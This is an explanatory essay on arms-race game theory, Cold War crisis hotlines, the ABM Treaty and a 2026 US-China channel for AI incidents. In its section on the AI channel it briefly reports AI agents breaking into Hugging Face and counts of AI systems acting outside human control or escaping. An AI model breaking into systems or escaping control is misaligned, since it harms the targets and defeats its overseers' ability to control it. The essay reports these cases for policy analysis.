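All this assumes that the rival sees the same danger. Suppose it believes q is 0.05 and p is 0.08. It still considers an 8% chance of catastrophe serious and agrees that mutual restraint would be better than mutual racing. But qL is 1 and (p − q)L is 0.6, so it races whatever the other side does. A government that believes q is 0.15 and p is 0.18 then does best by racing too, and both end up in the race that the more worried government wanted to avoid. If the worried government instead puts p at 0.25, it holds back and lets its rival race alone.

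Assurances of goodwill can't fix this, because the doubting government would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Either it would have to come to believe that q is above 10%, twice its current estimate, or an agreement would have to change the payoffs. If the two sides shared enough of the benefits to reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to below 4, the doubting government would prefer mutual restraint without changing its mind about the danger.

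In another case, racing alone seems fairly safe but racing together seems very dangerous, say with q at 0.05 and p at 0.25. Each side then wants the other to be the one that stops. A government gains by convincing its rival that it will never slow down, which makes it harder to talk honestly about the danger even though both sides believe it is real.

### Repeated play and the time it takes to catch a cheat

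Rivals can also sustain restraint without any catastrophe if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each promises to hold back until it catches the other racing, and then to race forever. Let d be the discount factor, the value a government puts on a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and the relationship might end.

If detection takes k rounds, a side that cheats earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. Restraint earns 3 every round. If each round counts d times as much as the one before, the weighted average payoff from cheating is 5(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏ, or 5 − 4dᵏ. Restraint is at least as good when dᵏ is 0.5 or more.

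A government with a discount factor of 0.9 will therefore keep its promise if its rival can detect cheating within six rounds, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. At seven rounds the figure falls to 0.48, and the government does better by cheating. A less patient government, with a discount factor of 0.7, will cheat unless its rival can catch it after a single round. A larger payoff from racing alone also requires faster detection. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, dᵏ would have to be at least 0.75, and the patient government would keep its promise only if its rival could detect cheating within two rounds.

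Inspection therefore serves a purpose that has little to do with trust. Satellites and other national technical means reduced how long a superpower could build missile silos in secret. Some cases needed closer inspection. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built equipment that distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a dangerous AI system before it did harm.

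Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments accepted international nuclear inspections, even though these limited their sovereignty, because they believed so strongly in the danger of nuclear war. If so, belief in the danger makes cheating less attractive and easier to detect.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, which reflects how many precautions it takes. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad it is for a team to lose. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

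Suppose there are two teams whose capability can be anything from 0 to 1.5, while dropping every precaution gains a team 1 point. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. A third team would raise the 25% to 50%. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind.

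The case for inspection can still hold, because the teams in this model race only once and can respond to what they learn only by cutting precautions. In repeated play, a government that learns of cheating can respond later, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. Openness therefore helps when rivals have time to react, but may hurt in a final sprint.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider cases that Armstrong and colleagues did not, in which a disaster can be much worse than losing to the most hated rival. In their model, two states each choose to pause, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or to race, which they assume carries a 15% risk. Both race if the harm from losing control is low enough, and both pause if it is high enough. In between, they find a stag hunt, which they call the world of trust, and a lopsided case in which the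 leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it. They find racing most likely when the two are nearly equal. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can count on winning. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. That affiliation doesn't change the thresholds that follow from the model, but the model can't establish where real governments fall relative to them.

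In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that respond to each other continuously, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The risk grows as that firm gets further ahead of safety research.

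At low risk, both firms race, and both do better than if they both paced themselves. At high risk, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the stag hunt. In one example, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

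Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when firms can hide their progress for a time. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, because otherwise a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. This is the same detection condition as before, except that the firms also risk a shared catastrophe. At high risk, pacing can last whatever the delay, and at low risk it fails even if the delay is very short. They suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models.

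Better safety can make firms either more or less willing to slow down. If research makes a given lead of capabilities over safety less dangerous, the firms have less reason to slow down. In the earlier example, cutting q from 0.15 to 0.09 would again make racing the best reply to restraint. But if safety research moves faster, the firms can advance faster without taking risks, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this favours pacing.

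Their version of pacing is demanding for the leader, which must wait while its rival catches up. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, find near-equality the most dangerous position. The models differ on whether the race ends with a winner. If a small lead at the right moment wins everything, equal rivals have the strongest reason to go as fast as they can. If both can keep earning and responding to each other for years, they can settle into equality. Nobody knows which better describes advanced AI, and a government that expects the race to end with a winner will find promises about later rounds much less persuasive.

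### Whether the powers answered each other

Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if governments respond to each other's conduct. If Soviet ministries did roughly the same thing each year, American restraint would have brought nothing in return. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, describe a scholarly dispute over whether great powers follow bureaucratic routine, reciprocate each other's actions, or act on forecasts of what their rivals will do. They criticize earlier studies for statistical errors and for mostly leaving out China.

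In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989 and found that the three countries reciprocated. They also found that relations improved in the later decades of that period, in a pattern of two steps forward and one step back.

This is encouraging for the repeated game, but it concerns relations in general, not just weapons. A government can answer a friendly gesture with another and keep building missiles. Reciprocity also means answering hostility with hostility, so a misunderstanding can set off a long hostile exchange. It is harder to tell who is responding to whom when there are three powers. When Soviet leaders became friendlier to Washington in 1972, they may have been responding to American policy or worried by President Nixon's visit to Beijing that February.

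### What the models leave out

All these models show what a sensible player would do given a set of payoffs. Jervis complained in 1991 that arms control theory had paid too little attention to where the payoffs come from. States go to war for territory, dominance or ideology, and he found it hard to name even one war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it started. If he is right, removing the temptation to strike first deals with one of the less common causes of war.

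He also pointed out that a government's choice depends on how it expects to do if peace lasts. In the example, each state gets 3 in every round of mutual restraint. A state that expects an agreement to leave it further behind each year would expect its 3 to shrink, and might race or even attack while it still could. The state in second place can see a freeze as permanent defeat even when the leader considers it fair.

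The models treat each country as one player with firm control over what it does, but a president may sincerely choose restraint and be unable to carry it out. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, lists problems of control as a source of uncertainty, along with imperfect intelligence and deception. Rivalry among the American armed services was one such problem. Advanced AI could present another, since private companies now do most of the work on it.

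Most of the models also have just two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the two are identical and that safety knowledge improves at a rate neither controls, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may join the race. A third developer could cause the catastrophe even if the other two kept their promises. The superpowers had a similar worry about the spread of nuclear weapons, but they had years to act because a new nuclear state needed reactors or enrichment plants before it could build a bomb.

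## The hotline and other channels for a crisis

Rivals can reciprocate each other's restraint, or warn each other about an accident, only if their messages arrive in time. In October 1962, one of the most important messages of the Cold War took most of a day to arrive.

### How slowly messages passed in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned from spy-plane photographs that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington. Six days later he announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent him a long private letter offering to remove them if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The American embassy in Moscow received it at about 4:45 p.m. Staff there had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections, and the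 last section reached the State Department more than eleven hours later.

The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that American missiles leave Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had increased his demands or his colleagues had overruled him. That day a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, while another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. In the evening the president's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be removed too, provided Moscow kept quiet about it. Dobrynin later recalled that he sent his coded telegrams home through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. When Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, he had his answer read out on the radio because that was the quickest way to reach Washington.

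Faster communication between the leaders would have removed only some of the danger. Early in the blockade, Washington sent Moscow a description of the small explosive charges that American ships would drop to make submarines surface. The Soviet government received it, but the submarine commanders apparently never did. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped such charges near the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready before others calmed him down. Historians dispute that account.

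### The teletype link of 1963

Thomas Schelling and others had proposed a direct line between the two capitals before the crisis. On 20 June 1963 American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed a memorandum to set one up "for use in time of emergency".

The two governments installed teletype machines, which send and print typed text, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own messages and served as a backup. The governments needed a backup because, over the years, a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident. At about 66 words a minute, the machines would have taken about 45 minutes to send Khrushchev's letter of nearly 3,000 words.

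The operators encrypted each message by mixing it with random characters from a punched tape that they used only once. Nobody can break such a code as long as the tape stays secret. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered copies to the other side through its embassy. The mixing machines were commercial products from a Norwegian company, so neither superpower had to reveal how its own codes worked.

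The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated what it received. The reader therefore had the sender's exact words and could check any doubtful phrase in the translation against them. The link opened on 30 August 1963, and operators tested it every hour from then on, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, using harmless text such as passages from literature. The first American test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the English alphabet and reportedly puzzled the Russians.

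Officials preferred text to voice because a telephone call would have required interpreters to work quickly, and a leader might have answered in anger or heard anger that wasn't there. With a printed message, he could consult his advisers before replying.

### What leaders used the link for

Israel attacked Egypt on the morning of 5 June 1967. Before eight o'clock in Washington, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to say that his government would work for a ceasefire and expected the Americans to press Israel to accept one. McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled asking why the duty officer was calling him about a message for the president, and learning that the line ended in the Pentagon. The American operators had asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin, and the Soviets answered "Comrade Kosygin". President Johnson's first reply used that greeting, which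 made some Soviet officials wonder whether he was joking.

The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin why, so that nobody in Moscow or Cairo would mistake them for an attack on Egypt. Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptians. This is the best example of the link working as its designers intended, because Johnson explained a movement that looked hostile before the other side had to guess its purpose.

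Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take "necessary actions, including military" if Israel didn't stop within hours. Johnson's advisers checked that the Russian text contained the word "military". Johnson then moved the American fleet closer to Syria while his diplomats pressed Israel to stop, and the fighting ended that day. The hotline made the threat clear and let Johnson answer it quickly. It's less clear that the hotline prevented a wider war, because Israel had by then taken most of the ground it wanted.

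In October 1973, when Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to protest that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and President Nixon promised to make Israel stop. But Brezhnev sent his most dangerous message, on 24 October, through Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who read it over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together and warned that he might otherwise act alone. The United States put its forces on a higher nuclear alert that night, and no Soviet troops arrived. By then the ambassador was evidently a fast enough channel, and Kissinger could ask him questions.

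On 28 December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to tell Brezhnev that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan threatened peace and could permanently damage relations. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Soviet special forces had killed the head of that government two days before his reply. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev had not told him the truth, and the exchange probably made relations worse.

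Nobody used the hotline during the false alarm of November 1979. Even a short question would have taken too long, because it had to be typed and translated, and a leader had to be awake to answer it. Brezhnev complained about the alarm several days later in a letter that Dobrynin delivered.

### From emergencies to routine notices

In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents and, on the same day, agreed to replace the cable with two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet. The satellites took over in 1978. Under an agreement of July 1984 the governments added fax machines, so that a leader could send a map showing where a ship or aircraft was.

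US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed going further, with centres where officials from both countries could work on nuclear incidents together. The Reagan administration accepted a narrower version, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to open separate Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres opened on 1 April 1988 and were staffed day and night, but they mainly handled routine business. They told each other about missile tests in advance, and later exchanged the notices about missiles and inspections that the INF and START treaties required. Fixed formats made the notices quick to translate and left little room for misleading wording.

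Routine messages also give practice to the people who may have to handle an emergency, and a kind of notice they have seen many times causes less alarm. But the notice still has to reach the right people. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews even though Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier.

In 2013 President Obama and President Putin agreed to use the centres to communicate about cyber incidents that seemed to come from each other's territory. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for the channel that the United States and China now want for AI. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the system to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The system was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but this message was an accusation, which Russian officials denied.

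### Why rivals can agree on a line, and why they may not answer it

Two presidents who disagree about a rival can both want a hotline to it. One who sees the rival mainly as an adversary keeps all his weapons, can make his threats clear, and may learn something about what the other side wants. One who worries more about a shared catastrophe wants the line for correcting mistakes. Even so, the Republican Party's 1964 platform complained that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had opened a hotline to a "sworn enemy" before setting one up with a friend.

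Brezhnev's message about Afghanistan shows that a leader can use the line to deceive. A leader launching a surprise attack could also use it to gain time by claiming that the first missile was an accident. The receiver therefore still needs satellites and radars to check what the sender says, and a message helps most when it explains something those sensors have already detected.

Crisis lines with China have had a more basic problem, which is that Chinese officials have not always taken the call. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's calls for about a week, although their governments had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer the telephone.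 The two defence ministries agreed on their own line in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call and the Chinese defence minister refused.

Chinese officials may have had several reasons for staying silent. An officer who speaks before the party leadership has taken a position risks his career, and refusing a call also shows displeasure. Chinese officers and scholars have also argued that crisis lines work like a seat belt for a reckless driver, because they make American patrols near China's coast feel safer and so encourage more of them. This argument has some merit, since lower risk also weakened the case for restraint in the earlier example of a race. But refusing calls has not stopped the patrols, and it doesn't make them safer for anyone.

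The Soviet-American link avoided part of this problem by using text. Unlike a telephone call, a printed message arrives even if the leader at the other end doesn't want to talk.

The two militaries have been talking more recently. They held a crisis communication meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and met again later that month to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. But both sides scheduled these meetings in a calm period, whereas the unanswered calls came within hours or days of an accident.

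### The AI incident channel of September 2026

The AI talks began with the Beijing summit of May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promising a protocol to keep the most capable models away from "nonstate actors". Four months later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which calls it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council's, which uses the term "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

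For now, the different names seem to reflect a disagreement about vocabulary, since Trump uses his term for AI in general. They would matter if one government thought the channel covered only systems far beyond today's. Neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

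Trade officials have led the work so far. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first round took place within the regular economic and trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that in 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the American side. Trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, which probably helped them reach an agreement, but they also run the dispute most likely to break it. In the week of the November summit, China's Commerce Ministry, whose spokesman had announced the AI dialogue, threatened countermeasures against new American chip controls. If either side suspends the trade talks, the AI talks may stop too, which is the kind of linkage the Palme Commission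 warned against.

### What would set off a warning

American experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, expected it to cover AI agents that break into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Only Triolo's trigger would clearly cover a break-in that did no damage.

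A low threshold for sending notices would produce many of them. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 306 cases of AI systems acting outside human control in July 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site. That is about ten a day, most of them presumably minor, and officials who received them all would soon stop reading carefully. With a high threshold, the first warning might come only after a hospital had lost power.

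The governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Warning a rival that an agent has escaped reveals what that agent can do, and perhaps how well the company's security works. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect such information. A government is most likely to give the warning despite this risk when the other side will notice the incident anyway and may mistake it for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that rivals who distrust each other could easily read AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. So governments may well report a breach that crosses the border, but they are much less likely to report an accident inside a laboratory, which might be the earlier warning of a loss of control.

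It is also unsettled who would set the terms. One expert summarized by aisafetychina wants both countries to report incidents to each other, but says China would not accept a framework that Washington defined alone.

Before a government can warn its rival, it has to find out what has happened. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own authorities. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this matters. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026, but according to its technical report that August, OpenAI found only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, American officials could have denied any American involvement in good faith for a week.

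Both countries already have rules for reporting some incidents at home, but neither set of rules provides for telling the other country about an AI incident. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though they were not written for AI agents that misbehave.

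### The reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, a week before the two governments announced the channel, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a mistake by an AI chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The US military did not comment, so the story remains an allegation.

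In the fuller version in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst with a special operations command used a chatbot during the war with Iran that spring to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly concluded the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Two sources said aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were ready to board when officials looked at the report again and called off the operation.

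Some commentators link the story to the channel because the talks resumed two days after it appeared. Neither government has made that link, as 虎嗅网 acknowledges. The AI dialogue also dates from May, although American officials could have known about the ship long before CNN did.

If the account is true, the AI incident channel would have been of little use. Until shortly before the operation, nobody in charge knew that AI had anything to do with the report, so nobody would have thought to send an AI warning. An ordinary crisis line could have helped if American officials had asked Beijing about the cargo. But they suspected a secret shipment of nuclear parts and would hardly have believed a denial. An official stopped the operation by checking the evidence.

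### Whether the channel works yet

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

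That is not especially slow, since the 1963 hotline opened 71 days after the memorandum and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took more than six months. But in both cases the two governments had already agreed in writing on what they would build. The announcements of September 2026 contain no details comparable to the cable route, machines and code tapes specified for the hotline.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The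 agreement also concerns how armies use AI, which an incident channel would not control. The formal dialogue was not due until 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, so the promises made in Shenzhen were not results of it.

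## The ABM Treaty and the limits on missile defence

Hotlines and notices leave each side free to build whatever weapons it likes. The United States and the Soviet Union made a larger concession in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, giving up the right to defend most of their territory against each other's long-range missiles. An ABM system uses radars to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. When American officials first suggested limiting these systems, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, thought it odd to limit a weapon that can only protect people.

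### How a shield can help the side that strikes first

Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a warhead. Against an attack of 100 or more warheads, they will stop about 70. If a rival strikes first with 1,000 warheads, that is 7% of the attack, and the remaining warheads would still ruin the country. But if the country strikes first and leaves its rival with 200 warheads, the same interceptors will stop 35% of the retaliation. The difference grows as the country adds interceptors.

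| Interceptors | Warheads getting through from a first strike of 1,000 | Warheads getting through from a retaliation of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 930 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 300 | fewer than 1 |

The last figure assumes that the defender fires five interceptors at each warhead and that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. Real interceptors would do much worse, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. But the rival's planners can't rely on that, so they have to assume that the shield works.

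The obvious response to a missile shield is to build more missiles. If a country wants 200 warheads to arrive despite 100 interceptors that would stop 70, it needs 270 to survive the first strike. If only one missile in five survives, it has to build 350 more to make up for the 70 warheads intercepted. The country with the shield then faces 350 more missiles and has a reason to add interceptors.

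Defending cities can also make a first strike more attractive, while defending missile silos can make it less attractive because more missiles survive. In the earlier example, each attacking warhead had an 80% chance of destroying a silo, and 200 of 1,000 missiles survived. If the victim had put 100 interceptors around its silos, about 256 would survive.

### Glassboro, 1967

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow. On 21 January President Johnson wrote to Kosygin proposing talks to "curb the strategic arms race", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. At a press conference in London on 9 February, Kosygin called defensive systems "a factor preventing the annihilation of people". Six days later the Communist Party newspaper Pravda reported his remarks as an offer to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons, according to *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*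 (Anderson, 1967) in the New York Times. Later that month Kosygin told Johnson he was willing to keep talking.

The two men met in June at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. At lunch on 23 June, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, urged Kosygin to accept limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. According to Read's short State Department digest of the talks, in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, Kosygin said offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons cost less than defensive ones, and complained of a "commercial approach". He seems to have understood McNamara as arguing against saving lives because of the expense. Cost was central for McNamara because a shield provides no lasting safety if a rival can cancel it for less than it cost to build.

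The National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified records, describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the talk. According to a memorandum in its collection (National Security Archive, 1967), a diplomat, apparently Soviet, later told an American official that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him. The diplomat had found McNamara much more convincing in private. The lunch also broke up before McNamara had finished, according to the memorandum. The diplomat indicated that the Soviet government had debated the problem at length, and that opponents of an agreement used technical arguments a diplomat couldn't answer.

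Johnson asked Kosygin repeatedly for a date and place for talks. Kosygin answered that Vietnam and the Middle East should come first, the kind of linkage the Palme Commission would later advise against. In the summer of 1968, the Soviet government finally agreed to begin talks. Johnson was about to announce them when Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia that August, and he called the talks off.

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened under President Nixon in November 1969, the two sides had almost exchanged positions. Soviet negotiators now wanted to limit missile defences first, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. In May 1971 the governments agreed to do both, with a treaty on defences and "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

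### What each side could build

The treaty's central rule banned any defence of the whole country, or a "base" for one. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they couldn't form a regional defence. The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974) cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept its missile-field site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but put it on inactive status in 1976.

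Much of the treaty, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, is meant to prevent a quick expansion of missile defences. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could not build launchers that reload rapidly or give ABM systems to allies. They also agreed not to turn air defence missiles into missile defences by testing them "in an ABM mode". The Americans said this phrase would cover, for example, testing an interceptor against a target that flew like a long-range missile. The rule therefore depended on tests the other side might observe, rather than on a missile's secret capabilities.

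The treaty regulated radars in the most detail because they took years to build, while a country could produce interceptors more quickly and hide them. A country that already had large radars across its territory could leave the treaty and have a working defence before its rival could respond. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but were badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

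The negotiators also set a general ceiling for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) limited a radar's potential, defined as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, to three million. A radar with a 600-square-metre antenna could therefore emit at most 5,000 watts on average. Early-warning radars under the border rule were exempt, as were radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance. The exemption for space tracking later caused a serious dispute.

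### Satellites and a private place to complain

The treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other's territory, so each would rely on its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means, which had to operate within international law. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. These promises gave reconnaissance satellites, whose photographs both governments treated as secret, a recognized role in keeping the peace. They also made it a violation to hide a new missile field under camouflage.

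The negotiators accordingly limited weapons that could be counted from satellites. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive weapons, signed the same day and often called SALT I, barred both sides for five years from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the totals at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, provided each retired older launchers as it approached its limit. Satellite photographs could show a silo being dug or a submarine in dock, but not the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone, which the agreement did not limit.

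The agreement also left out bombers and mobile missiles. The Americans gave up their demand for a ban on land-based mobile missiles and instead declared that deploying any would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviets declared that they could build more submarines if Britain or France added to theirs. The Americans rejected this claim, and both sides signed without settling it.

Any agreement this detailed produces doubtful cases, so the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss them. Each could ask about suspicious activity and volunteer information. In one early case, the Americans complained that Soviet technicians had used an air defence radar during missile tests, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets objected to covers that American crews put over missile silos during construction, and the Americans made the covers smaller.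 Because the commission met in private, either side could change its conduct without admitting a violation. According to the introduction to the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' collection, every issue the United States raised there ended with the activity stopping or with a satisfactory explanation, but that description doesn't fit the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

### Had the two sides learned the same lesson?

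Supporters of arms control have often described the ABM Treaty as the result of shared learning. In 1967 Kosygin said that missile defences saved lives. Over the next five years, American officials and scientists repeatedly argued to their Soviet counterparts for limiting them. In 1972 Brezhnev signed the treaty, whose preamble states that limiting missile defences would help curb the offensive arms race and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

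John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), shows that some of the Americans who shaped the treaty had not learned that lesson. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet one. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The Senate approved its first phase in August only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

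Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for the rest of the planned missile defences, so they favoured a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States. When senators seemed more willing in 1970 to pay for defences of missile fields, the two men regretted the low limits their government had just proposed. The following year American negotiators asked for four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. Later the Defense Department wanted thousands of interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union stayed limited to defending Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused because they thought the Soviet Union would accept only equal terms.

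Maurer describes the treaty as a compromise between officials who wanted stability and officials who wanted an advantage. The first group got strict limits immediately, while the second kept a working site, the right to test and do research, and a clause allowing either side to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. Soviet negotiators thought the clause unnecessary, but Laird's side saw it as a way to leave the treaty once American technology and politics had improved. In a 2022 book, Maurer argues more generally that American leaders used arms control to steer the rivalry towards areas where the United States was strong.

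In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) gives more weight to American weakness. Nixon wanted money for missile defence partly to bargain with, because the Soviet Union was building missiles fast. But the public reaction against the Vietnam War had turned Congress against expensive new weapons, and the treaty was the best deal he could still get. Nixon told Congress that the agreements would reduce "the causes of fear" on both sides, but he privately shared many of his critics' doubts.

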